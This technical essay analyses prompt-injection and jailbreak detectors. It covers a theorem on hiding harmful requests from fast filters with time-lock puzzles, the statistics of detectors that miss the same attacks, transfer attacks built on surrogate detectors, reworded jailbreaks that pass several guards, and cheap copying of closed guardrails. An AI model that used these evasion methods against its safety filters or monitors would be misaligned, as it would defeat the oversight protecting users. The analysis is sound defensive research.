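Fairoze and colleagues conclude that reliable detection takes resources comparable to the protected model's. The results for DeepSeek-R1 fit this conclusion, since it gave both attacks high scores but was almost 70 times slower than the first Prompt Guard. The attack had also defeated this same model on DeepSeek's own service. Using it as a filter would give up the speed and non-LLM design that made a separate detector attractive. Using more compute for detection also did not reliably help, since Qwen3-32B's scores stayed low even with reasoning.

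The small encoders fit the conclusion less well. Three of them gave at least one of the attacks a mean score above 0.9, and two of those three took about 5 milliseconds. They cannot have solved the puzzles, so they were probably reacting to how strange the text looked. A detector can block a hidden request without recovering it by flagging anything that looks like a puzzle, if the operator accepts false alarms on harmless ciphers. These scores do not show how many false alarms there would be.

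Mean scores are also not detection rates. The researchers set each detector's threshold on a separate benchmark, and the thresholds range from 0.0036 for Protect AI to 0.9999 for the first Prompt Guard. Protect AI's mean score of 0.01 is therefore above its threshold, while Prompt Guard's 0.99 is below its own. Still, PIGuard and Protect AI differ strikingly. Both are DeBERTa classifiers of the same size, but each gave a high score to the attack that the other scored low.

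### The impossibility theorem

The idea behind controlled-release attacks comes from a theorem in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025). The theorem concerns a filter that must pass nearly all innocent prompts and block those that make a model produce harmful output. The filter's developer can query the model during training, but the filter lacks full access to the model's internals when it is in use.

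The theorem makes three main assumptions: the filter runs significantly faster than the model, innocent prompts are varied enough that a generator *G* of them makes many random choices, and time-lock puzzles exist. Someone can create a time-lock puzzle quickly, but nobody can solve it without a set amount of sequential computation. Under these assumptions, for any such *G* there are an adversarial generator *G′* and a model *M′* such that prompts from *G′* make *M′* produce harmful output, but no sufficiently fast filter can distinguish them from *G*'s prompts.

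The puzzle in the proof is to compute

f(n, r) = r^(2ᵗ) mod n

where *n* is the product of two secret primes. The only known way to do this without the primes is to square *r* repeatedly, *t* times in a row, and extra processors do not help. Someone who knows the primes *p* and *q* can first reduce the exponent 2ᵗ modulo (p − 1)(q − 1). Take n = 3 × 11 = 33, r = 2 and t = 5. Squaring five times gives 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4. With the primes, the exponent 32 becomes 32 mod 20 = 12, and 2¹² mod 33 is also 4. The shortcut saves nothing here, but if *t* were a million, the reduced exponent would still be below 20. In a real puzzle *n* is far too large to factor.

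The attacker encrypts a harmful request with a key derived from the puzzle's solution, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an innocent-looking prompt. A language model generates text by using random bits to choose among likely next tokens. If two words are equally likely, for instance, a 0 can select one and a 1 the other. Anyone with the same generator can recover the bits from the text. *G′* runs the innocent generator but replaces the random bits with the puzzle and the encrypted request. Both look random to a fast filter, so the choice of words does too. *M′* recovers the bits, takes the time to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

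For any filter that is fast enough relative to *t*, the proof bounds the difference

|P(flag a hidden attack) − P(flag an innocent prompt)| ≤ δ

where δ shrinks as the puzzle's security parameter grows. The filter's recall on these attacks is thus at most its false positive rate plus δ. A filter that flags 1% of innocent prompts catches hardly more than 1% of the attacks, which is no better than flagging prompts at random.

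The result is much weaker evidence about ordinary attacks. It proves that some model exists for which filtering fails, but *M′* contains a procedure for recovering and solving puzzles that no developer would normally build. Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had seemed theoretical until an attacker used it in 2016 to steal more than 60 million dollars. That is a good reason to look for practical versions of the weakness, but it does not show that current models have it.

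Controlled-release prompting is one such practical version, though Fairoze and colleagues say it has no formal connection to the proof. Nothing guarantees that their puzzles can't be solved faster. The puzzles also look like puzzles, which may be why some small encoders gave them high scores, whereas the theorem's hidden prompts look like ordinary ones. The theorem does not rule out a fast filter that catches nearly all the injections attackers actually send, which are usually worded differently from harmless text.

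The theorem applies to any fast filter, whether it is a rule set, an encoder or a small LLM. It also covers several fast detectors running side by side, because together they are still one fast filter. All of them would miss the theorem's hidden prompts at once, however different their architectures and training data are.

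## The arithmetic of combining detectors

One detector will often catch an ordinary attack that another misses, because ordinary attacks are not built like the theorem's hidden prompts. How much a second detector helps depends on how often both miss the same attack.

### Two miss rates and a correlation

Suppose one detector has a miss rate of p₁ and another has a miss rate of p₂. For each attack, record a 1 for every detector that misses it and a 0 for every detector that catches it. If ρ is the correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros, then by the definition of correlation

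P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent (ρ = 0), the share of attacks that gets past both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. At ρ = 0.5, that share is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%, so the second detector roughly halves the number of missed attacks instead of cutting it to a tenth. The second detector stops helping only at ρ = 1, when the two miss exactly the same attacks.

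*Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Sarna and Lin, 2025) defines the correlation of two classifiers' errors in the same way, and reports substantial correlations among models that share similar algorithms, training data or a foundation model.

A weaker detector can therefore be the better partner. Suppose the first detector misses 10% of attacks. Adding one that misses 30% independently brings the joint miss rate down to 3%, while adding one that misses 10%, with a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between their misses, brings it down to only 5.5%. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, similarly noted that the two best network intrusion detection systems on a ranked list do not necessarily make the best pair.

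A correlation that looks modest can also mean that the second detector is useless. If one detector misses 10% of attacks and the other misses 40%, ρ can't exceed about 0.41. At that value, the weaker detector misses every attack that the stronger one misses.

### Why separately built detectors fail together

Two developers who never communicate may still build detectors that tend to miss the same attacks. The standard explanation comes from research on N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the system uses the majority answer. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that developing programs separately does not make their failures independent.

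Their argument carries over to detectors. Imagine all the detectors that developers might have built for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that would miss attack *x*. Now pick two of these detectors at random. For one particular attack, the two picks are independent, so both detectors miss it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all attacks gives

P(both miss) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

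The average miss rate of a single detector is E[θ], so the first term is the joint miss rate under independence. The variance is the amount by which the actual joint miss rate exceeds this, and it is zero only if every attack is equally difficult.

Suppose nine in ten attacks are easy, with θ = 0.02, and one in ten is hard, with θ = 0.82, where θ is the probability that a detector misses the attack. Each detector misses 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 10% of attacks on average. Both miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8%, which corresponds to a correlation of ρ = 0.64 between their misses. This correlation arises even though neither developer copied the other, because both detectors tend to miss the hard attacks, which in practice might be injections worded like ordinary requests.

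Adding detectors from this population reduces misses slowly. About 1.4% of attacks would get past all ten detectors, compared with one in ten billion if the detectors were independent. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe how several programs fail together, and a second population shows why. If 6.6% of attacks evade every detector and each detector misses 3.6% of the rest, the average miss rate is again 10% and ρ is again 0.64, but 6.6% of attacks would get past ten detectors, rather than 1.4%.

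### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee's model draws both programs from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to programs developed by different methods, so that an input can be hard for one method and easy for another. If θ_A(x) and θ_B(x) are the probabilities that detectors of types A and B miss attack *x*, and Q_A and Q_B are their average miss rates, then

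P(both miss) = Q_A Q_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It cannot be negative if one underlying difficulty raises both miss rates, as Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI systems that write and check software. For any two attacks, the harder one has a θ_A and a θ_B at least as high as the easier one's, so the two differences never have opposite signs and their product is never negative. The covariance is half the average of that product.

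But the covariance can be negative when the detectors have different weaknesses. Suppose half of all attacks use altered spelling and half use unusual wording. Detector A misses 2% of the first kind and 18% of the second, while B misses 18% of the first kind and 2% of the second. Each misses 10% overall. If their misses are independent within each kind, both detectors miss 0.02 × 0.18 = 0.36% of attacks, compared with the 1% expected if their misses were independent across all attacks. Meta's first detector and the second version of Protect AI's detector showed roughly this pattern in Hackett and colleagues' test.

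Even when the miss rates of two different methods have positive covariance, combining them should do no worse than combining similar methods. If the two miss rates have the same variance across attacks, their covariance cannot exceed that variance. This is why *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls the Eckhardt–Lee result the worst case.

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to pursue such differences. With separation, the developers work apart, and the best they can hope for is independent failures. With forced diversity, someone requires them to use different methods. With tailored diversity, the designer knows which attacks get past one layer and chooses another that is strong against them. An operator who buys detectors from two companies gets separation at most, and less than that if both companies trained on the same public datasets.

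Tailoring requires miss rates for each type of attack, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that evaluations often report only averages. They also give a bound that does not assume independence. If P(Cᵢ) is the share of attacks of type *i*, then

P(both miss) ≤ Σᵢ P(Cᵢ) × min(Q_A|i, Q_B|i)

where Q_A|i is A's miss rate on that type. In the spelling and wording example the bound is 2%. So even if the misses overlap as much as possible within each type, the pair still misses at most a fifth of what either detector misses alone.

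### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. After a program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran it on a million more inputs and compared its 241 outputs on each with those of a trusted reference program.

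The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight of the 27 programs failed.

Programs written at different universities also failed together. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. One common mistake was to test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, forgetting that an angle of 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and they thought the specification was not at fault. One explanation they suggest is that some parts of a problem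 are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. Eckhardt and Lee's θ describes this situation.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the originators of N-version programming, and his former students objected to the experiment. They blamed a casual development process and inadequate testing, and said their own experiment at UCLA had given different results. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had lower failure rates than those reported from earlier UCLA experiments. They added that the UCLA group had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided, although different faults can make programs fail on the same input. A later NASA experiment with 20 programs also led researchers to reject independence. These points are a strong reply on independence, but the original experiment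 covered only one small problem, as Knight and Leveson had said themselves.

A majority vote of three programs still cut the average failure rate by a factor of about 17, from 0.0007 for a single program to 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001. Knight and Leveson claimed only that the benefit of using several versions can be much smaller than the theory of independent failures predicts.

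In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two programs failed on the same input for 429 of the million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Among the 17 Rust programs, the figures were 419 and 5.

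Many of the failures came from one geometric error. The programs used the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle containing them, and the two sometimes differ. The error appeared across tools and languages. Among pairs of programs written with different tools, where both failed at least once, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, not much less than the 34 of 52 (65%) for pairs written with the same tool.

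A single program averaged 387 failures per million tests, and a majority vote of three programs averaged 131. More than half of the failures came from one bad program, which two better programs can outvote. Without it, a single program would have averaged about 173 failures, so most of the improvement seems to come from outvoting that program. According to Ghanem, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also found substantial shared failures.

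Neither experiment gives a value of ρ for injection detectors. Programs fail because of mistakes, while a detector also misses attacks because its method cannot recognise them. Littlewood and Strigini therefore expected intrusion detectors to fail more often than such programs. They also expected a better chance of predicting which pairs of detectors would fail together, because a designer can look at what evidence each one uses.

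### Any flag, a majority or all of them

An operator who runs several detectors needs a rule for combining their verdicts. The any-flag rule blocks a text if at least one detector flags it. A majority vote blocks it if more than half do, and a unanimous rule, which is Vigil's default setting, blocks it only if all do.

The table compares these rules for three detectors that each miss 10% of attacks and flag 1% of harmless texts. The "uneven" columns use the attacks from the earlier example, where one in ten is hard to detect. In these columns, one in a hundred harmless texts is also especially likely to be flagged, perhaps because it discusses security. Each detector has an 80% chance of flagging such a text and a 0.2% chance of flagging any other harmless text.

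| Rule | Attacks missed, independent | Attacks missed, uneven | Harmless texts flagged, independent | Harmless texts flagged, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% |
| Any of three | 0.1% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| At least two of three | 2.8% | 9.3% | 0.03% | 0.9% |
| All three | 27.1% | 15.2% | 0.0001% | 0.5% |

The any-flag rule catches at least as many attacks as its best detector, but it also includes every detector's false alarms. When detectors share errors, the rule catches fewer attacks than it would if their errors were independent, but it also raises somewhat fewer false alarms because the detectors tend to flag the same harmless texts.

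Uneven difficulty hurts majority voting more. Voting improves both rates when errors are independent, but hardly improves either when difficulty is uneven. If most detectors miss a hard attack, the vote misses it too, and adding voters makes a miss more likely. In the uneven example, a vote of five detectors misses 9.6% of attacks, slightly more than a vote of three. Eckhardt and Lee asked whether adding programs beyond some optimal number might do harm, and in this example going from three voters to five does.

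Comparing a stack that flags a text when any of its detectors does with one of those detectors at the same threshold is unfair, because the stack raises more false alarms. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless texts would have to set each of three independent detectors to about 0.33%, where each would miss more attacks than it would at 1%. A fair comparison is between that stack and the best single detector set to 1%.

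### When attacks are rare

Even a low false positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an application receives a million inputs, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% catches 90 attacks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, fewer than 1%, are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.009%.

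If a second detector has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, the pair catches 99 attacks under the any-flag rule and raises about 19,900 false alarms. That is nine more attacks caught and about 9,900 more false alarms, or 1,100 for each additional catch. If both detectors must flag an input to raise an alarm, the pair catches 81 attacks with about 100 false alarms, so 45% of its alarms are real.

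That large improvement depends on the detectors making independent errors on harmless texts. When some harmless texts trigger false alarms more easily than others, as in the table, about 6,400 false alarms remain even when both detectors must agree. Two detectors that learned to react to the same trigger words would raise false alarms on the same texts.

Whether these numbers are acceptable depends on what an alarm triggers. Ten thousand extra log entries do little harm, but ten thousand blocked customers or manual reviews may do more harm than the attacks would have.

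### Inputs that an attacker chooses

All of these calculations average over a fixed distribution of inputs. Eckhardt and Lee explicitly assume that successive inputs arrive independently and that the probability of each kind stays the same. That may be reasonable for radar echoes, but an attacker can change what they send.

In the example with one hard attack in ten, suppose the attackers notice which attacks succeed and send only the hard ones. Each detector now misses 82% of attacks, and 67% get past both. Since all the attacks are now equally difficult, the variance of θ is zero and the misses are independent. A researcher who tested the detectors on these attacks would find no correlation between their misses. A low ρ is reassuring only if the miss rates are also low on the attacks that people actually send.

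Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probability models in security. They argue that although an attacker acts deliberately, the defender doesn't know what will arrive next, and probability is suitable for expressing that uncertainty. They also acknowledge that intruders who discover a hole may exploit it intensively until someone fixes it, and that attackers control the mix of attacks. Their argument justifies using a probability for the next unknown attack, but not assuming that a detector will miss the same fraction of attacks as it did last year.

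If 1% of attacks get past both detectors, an attacker who sends 100 unrelated attacks has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who can query both detectors and see their scores can instead revise a single text until it passes. For this attacker, the joint miss rate on a benchmark gives only the chance of success on the first attempt.

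## Why an attack on one detector can work on another

A transfer attacker edits a text to lower its score on a surrogate detector, then sends it to the real detector, the target. The attack works if the edits also lower the target's score.

### The angle between two gradients

The simplest case is a pair of linear detectors, each of which converts a text into a list of numbers **x** and computes the score b + **w** · **x**. The vector **w** is the detector's gradient. It points in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. Let **w** be the target's gradient and **ŵ** the surrogate's. To lower the surrogate's score as much as possible with a change of length ε, the attacker moves directly against its gradient:

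**δ** = −ε **ŵ** / ‖**ŵ**‖

The same change alters the target's score by

**w** · **δ** = −ε ‖**w**‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. If the angle is zero, the attack works as well as one computed from the target itself. At 90 degrees it has no effect, and beyond 90 degrees it raises the target's score.

Suppose the target's gradient has length 2 and an attack scores 1.2 above the target's threshold. An attacker who knows the target needs a change of length 0.6. If the attacker instead follows the gradient of a surrogate, and that gradient has a cosine of 0.3 to the target's, the same change lowers the target's score by only 0.36. The attack can still work, but it needs a change of length 2.0, more than three times as long. Two random directions in 384 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.05, positive or negative, so detectors with a cosine of 0.3 have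 a lot in common, even though the angle between their gradients is about 73 degrees.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived this rule in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* for any classifier that is roughly linear over the range of the change. They also point out that attacks that fool the surrogate with high confidence transfer better than those that only just fool it. In the example, an attacker who stopped as soon as they fooled the surrogate would probably fail to fool the target.

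Demontis and colleagues tested the theory on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, using SVMs, logistic regression, random forests, neural networks and other classifiers. In the digit test, the target and the surrogate learned from separate sets of 5,900 images each, and the surrogate received no labels from the target. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradient was more closely aligned with the target's. The size of the target's gradient also mattered, since within each type of classifier that they could attack directly, the simpler version had smaller gradients and was harder to fool.

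Simpler surrogates also usually produced better attacks. A complex surrogate's score surface has dips that come from its particular training sample, and an attack that exploits one of them may do nothing to a target that lacks it. Demontis and colleagues warn that complexity is comparable only between models of the same type, so their result does not mean that a word-count model is a better surrogate for an encoder than another encoder.

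### Edits to text

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, but has to change text by whole words or characters. Demontis and colleagues work out the best attack when the sum of all the changes is limited, and it concentrates on the features with the largest gradients. Against a detector that uses word counts, that means removing the words that raise its score most or adding the words that lower it most. Transfer then depends less on the overall angle between the two detectors' gradients than on whether a few words affect both scores in the same way.

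Suppose the surrogate gives "ignore" a weight of +4 and "urgent" a weight of +3, while the target gives them +4 and −3. The cosine is (16 − 9)/25 = 0.28. Deleting "ignore" lowers both scores by 4, so that edit transfers completely. Deleting "urgent" lowers the surrogate's score by 3 but raises the target's by 3. An attacker who could make only one edit would delete "ignore", because it has the larger weight in the surrogate, and would do far better than the cosine suggests. Hackett and colleagues modestly improved their attacks on Azure's detector by ranking words with Protect AI's, which is consistent with this kind of partial agreement.

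The linear rule works less well for encoder classifiers. Replacing one token with another changes the vector at that position by a large amount, and the score may not change linearly over that distance. Two detectors with different tokenisers also don't share a common list of input numbers, so there is no angle to compute. A researcher could instead give both detectors the same edited texts and compare how each edit changes their scores.

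An edited injection must also still work on the protected model, which rules out many edits that would lower a detector's score. Demontis and colleagues represent this kind of requirement as a set of permitted changes. A malware author, for example, can add instructions that never run but has to preserve the program's harmful function.

An attack can transfer to random forests and keyword rules even though they have no gradient, because the attacker can compute the edits on a surrogate model that has one.

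### Where the similarity comes from

The gradient rule describes how similar two detectors are but doesn't explain why. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the similarity to the data. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

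E[y f(x)] > 0

and non-robust if an attacker's permitted changes δ can reverse that relationship:

E[min over δ of y f(x + δ)] < 0

Ordinary training leads a classifier to use any useful feature, whether or not it is robust. Two classifiers trained on similar data are therefore likely to learn some of the same non-robust features, and an attack that reverses those features will fool both.

To test whether fragile features carry real information, the researchers altered photographs so that a trained model assigned them to a different class, though people could hardly see the change. They labelled each photograph with its new class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", and trained a new model on these photographs. The new model classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly when the new classes were chosen at random, and 43.7% when all photographs from the same original class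 got the same wrong label. Normal training gave 95.3%, and guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The new model had therefore learned something true about the classes from the nearly invisible changes.

Ilyas and colleagues then trained five network architectures on a dataset made in this way with the model ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the most from it were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial images. Their explanation predicts this pattern, though five architectures are a small sample. The researchers also cite work by Nakkiran, who built adversarial images that did not transfer and found that a model could not learn a good classifier from them. So fragile features can explain transfer, but not every adversarial example. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones.

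Trigger words in text fit the definition of a non-robust feature quite well. In a detector's training data, "ignore" predicts an attack, but an attacker can often replace it easily. Unlike the non-robust features in images, trigger words are visible to people. Ilyas and colleagues tested only images, so their experiments cannot show how much of the transfer between text detectors comes from non-robust features.

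Two other explanations concern how developers build detectors. Detectors fine-tuned from the same pretrained encoder start with the same internal representation of text, so an edit that misleads the encoder may mislead all of them. Detectors trained on the same labels may learn the same mistakes even with different encoders. All four explanations can be true together, but they imply different effects on transfer when a defender changes one thing. In this table, changing the architecture includes changing the pretrained encoder.

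| Explanation | Only the architecture changes | Only the training data change | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar gradients and a simple surrogate | Transfer depends on the new angle | Transfer depends on the new angle, and a simple surrogate helps | Transfer depends on the new angle |
| Fragile features in the data | Transfer mostly survives | Transfer survives if the new data contain the same features | Transfer survives if the new data contain the same features |
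| Shared pretrained encoder | Transfer drops sharply | Transfer mostly survives | Transfer drops sharply |
| Shared training labels | Transfer mostly survives | Transfer drops where the labels differ | Transfer drops where the labels differ |

The gradient rule makes the weakest predictions, because it requires measuring the angle in each case. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026), a study of detectors for AI-generated images, separates the other causes more directly by varying the training data and the detection method, first one at a time and then together. It reports that the detectors remained highly vulnerable even when the attacker knew neither the data nor the method. This favours the explanation based on fragile features. But all the detectors judge images by reconstructing them, so even the different methods have something important in common.

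### Image attacks that hardly transfer

In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) found almost no transfer between four guard models that check images and text together. Their attack makes a guard classify harmless images as unsafe. An attacker might spread such images online so that a rival's service refuses requests that include them. The attack changes each pixel slightly until the guard's vision encoder gives the image an embedding close to those of unsafe images. It also pushes the guard directly towards the verdict "unsafe".

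The attack succeeded 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the guard it was built for, and 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on other guards. Images built for Llama Guard 3 Vision, for example, fooled LLaVA-Guard 0.9% of the time and Qwen-Guard 3.7%. The attack often still worked on the original guard after the images were disturbed. In a test with smaller pixel changes, compressing, smoothing or blurring the images lowered the success rate on that guard from 78.4% to between 61.4% and 71.2%.

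Shi and colleagues attribute the attack's poor transfer to the guards' different vision encoders. This is plausible because the attack targets one encoder's embedding. But the four guards also differ in other ways, so the test does not isolate the encoder's effect. LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard come from the same project, so they may share training labels. If they do, sharing labels was not enough to make the attack transfer.

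The result may not apply to evasion attacks, which hide something harmful, because a guard that is easy to trigger falsely can still be hard to evade, and vice versa. Under the any-flag rule, low transfer helps the defender against evasion, since the attack has to get past every detector. It doesn't protect the stack from attacks that cause false alarms, which need to trigger only one.

A similar pattern appeared in text, where the string built to evade an activation probe on Qwen3-4B hardly affected Protect AI's classifier.

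### Reworded prompts that pass several guards

Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, report the opposite result for reworded requests. They studied systems in which a model writes several answers and a scoring program picks the best. Their attack, RefDiv, starts from a harmful request and, without using a guard, searches for effective rewordings by recombining sentences and swapping words for synonyms. At first it favours versions that steer the model towards compliant answers, and later those that make the model's answers most alike.

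Prompts evolved on Llama 3.1 8B got past Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and two OpenAI moderation services about 82% of the time on average. Belonging to the same model family as Llama 3.1 8B might explain why the two Llama Guards missed them. It can't explain all the misses, because one of the OpenAI services let through more prompts than either Llama Guard.

The paper's discussion of guards gives no pass rate for the same requests before rewording, so we can't tell from the 82% how much the search contributed. The guards may miss most requests presented as a text-editing task, which is how the prompts evolved on Llama were usually worded. RefDiv still had a success rate of 42.7% after Nahin and colleagues used a perplexity filter to remove the prompts with the highest perplexity.

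Rewording may transfer better than changes to pixels or tokens because it removes evidence from the text itself. A token-level attack exploits how one encoder or tokeniser represents an odd string, which another detector may represent differently. If an attacker rewords an obvious command as an ordinary-sounding request, every detector that relied on the obvious wording loses the same clue. Comparing Shi's images with Nahin's prompts does not test this hypothesis, because the two attacks also differ in medium, purpose and whether they targeted a detector.

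Attacks on agents and other LLMs give the hypothesis mixed support. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) used injections based on human persuasion. When an injection hijacked GPT-5 on a task, it also hijacked other models on that task 82.5% of the time on average. For DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, the figure was 39.1%. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found the same asymmetry among 2,679 attacks from a public competition. Attacks that worked on GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 succeeded more than 10% of the time on every other model except Opus, where they succeeded 1% to 5% of the time.

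This asymmetry resembles Eckhardt and Lee's account of inputs that are hard for every system. An attack that beats a robust model is probably strong, so it tends to beat weaker models too. The asymmetry is consistent with the finding that simple surrogates work well, because that finding concerns attacks computed from gradients, while these attacks were selected by whether they succeeded. Studies of image classifiers disagree about whether robust surrogates produce stronger attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that they do, while *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) finds no reliable relationship.

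Fluent rewording can also fail to transfer. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) built attacks against a monitored Mistral model and sent them unchanged to a monitored Qwen model. AutoDAN, the rewording algorithm that RefDiv extends, produced harmful answers from an unmonitored Qwen model 31.7% of the time, but produced harmful answers that also escaped the monitor only 0.5% of the time. For an attack called Multilingual, the figures were 24.2% and 13.2%. Readable wording alone was therefore not enough to evade this monitor. However, the monitor reads activations and depends on a secret key, so it is not a separate detector, and the key may have stopped attacks that an ordinary text classifier would miss.

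None of these studies ran a proper test, which would start with rewording and token-level attacks that work equally well on one detector, then try both on several others.

### Copying a closed guardrail

An attacker without a similar surrogate may be able to build one by querying the target. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried this on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, starting each copy from Llama 3.1 8B and spending less than $85 on queries. The copy answers a prompt, the commercial service scores the answer, and the training algorithm uses that score as a reward. The software then combines and varies the prompts on which the copy and the service differ most, so that further training concentrates on those disagreements.

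The paper's abstract reports a "rule matching rate" above 0.92, but that figure comes from a multiple-choice questionnaire about ethical values, so it doesn't measure whether the copy and the original block the same prompts. The copies also separated attacks from harmless prompts with 84% to 90% accuracy. That accuracy was measured against the correct labels, and a copy could score well while making different mistakes from the original.

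The toxicity of the replies gives a better idea of how the copies behaved. These are Llama Guard's scores for replies to attack prompts, where lower means less toxic:

| Service | Jailbreaks: original | Jailbreaks: copy | Injections: original | Injections: copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

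The copies matched the originals fairly closely on injections but let through far more jailbreaks. ChatGPT's copy scored eight times as high as the original. The attacker sees only the whole service's output, so a copy may imitate the refusals of the model behind the guardrail as well as the guardrail itself.

In their section on "transferability", Yao and colleagues test copies trained on jailbreaks against injections, and copies trained on injections against jailbreaks. They did not build attacks on a copy and send them to the original service. Their experiment shows that an attacker can cheaply build a rough imitation, but not that the imitation is useful for developing attacks on the original.

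The gradient rule suggests that a copy is more useful to an attacker the more closely its gradient aligns with the target's. In the linear example, raising the cosine from 0.3 to 0.6 would halve the change the attacker needs, from 2.0 to 1.0. Agreement on ordinary prompts doesn't guarantee close alignment, because two detectors can give the same verdicts for different reasons and respond differently to an edit. A closed classifier that returns a label or score for every query would probably be easier to copy than a chat service, since the attacker would see its verdicts directly. Attackers don't need to copy the open encoders because they can download them.

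## Measurements of whether detectors fail together

If attacks transfer poorly between two detectors, the detectors probably miss different attacks, but an operator can't tell from this how many attacks get past both. If the attacks are fixed, a researcher can run both detectors on them and count the ones that both miss. Counting is harder when the attacker adapts, because the prompt that gets past one detector may not be the prompt that gets past the other.

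### Three quantities

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) distinguishes three quantities that are easy to confuse. The first is behaviour-level overlap. An attacker works from a list of harmful requests, called behaviours, and attacks each safeguard separately. The overlap is between the behaviours that get past one safeguard and those that get past the other. The second is co-failure, the number of prompts that both safeguards miss when given the same prompts. This is the quantity in the formula for joint misses. The third is how often an attacker succeeds against the whole stack at once.

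Suppose an attacker wants a model to write a phishing email. One wording of the request gets past detector A but not B, and another gets past B but not A. Both detectors have failed on the same behaviour, but the attacker still needs a single wording that gets past both. Attacking A and B separately can't show whether such a wording exists.

Most published comparisons measure only co-failure on fixed test sets, or something close to it.

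### Five text detectors on attacks against web agents

In *WAInjectBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran five text detectors on 991 attacks against web agents (models that browse and act on websites) and 2,707 harmless texts. One, known-answer detection, tells an LLM to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text, and flags the text if the LLM does not repeat the key. DataSentinel is an LLM fine-tuned for the same test. PromptArmor asks GPT-4o whether the text contains an injection. The other two are Prompt Guard 2 and a logistic regression on frozen embeddings.

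| Detector or rule | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Known-answer detection | 0% | 0.1% |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| DataSentinel | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| PromptArmor | 27.6% | 0.1% |
| Any of the five | 30.8% | 1.7% |
| Majority of the five | 5.9% | 0% |

If the detectors' misses were independent, the any-flag rule would have caught about 46% of the attacks. It caught 30.8%, so the misses overlap heavily. Most of the overlap comes from three groups of attacks: image captions and web page elements that contain no explicit instruction, and pop-ups in which other text obscures the instruction. These groups make up 606 of the 991 attacks, and the five detectors together caught only 20 of those 606. They are examples of what Eckhardt and Lee describe as inputs that are hard for every system, probably because the detectors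 look for instructions and the captions and web page elements contain no explicit ones.

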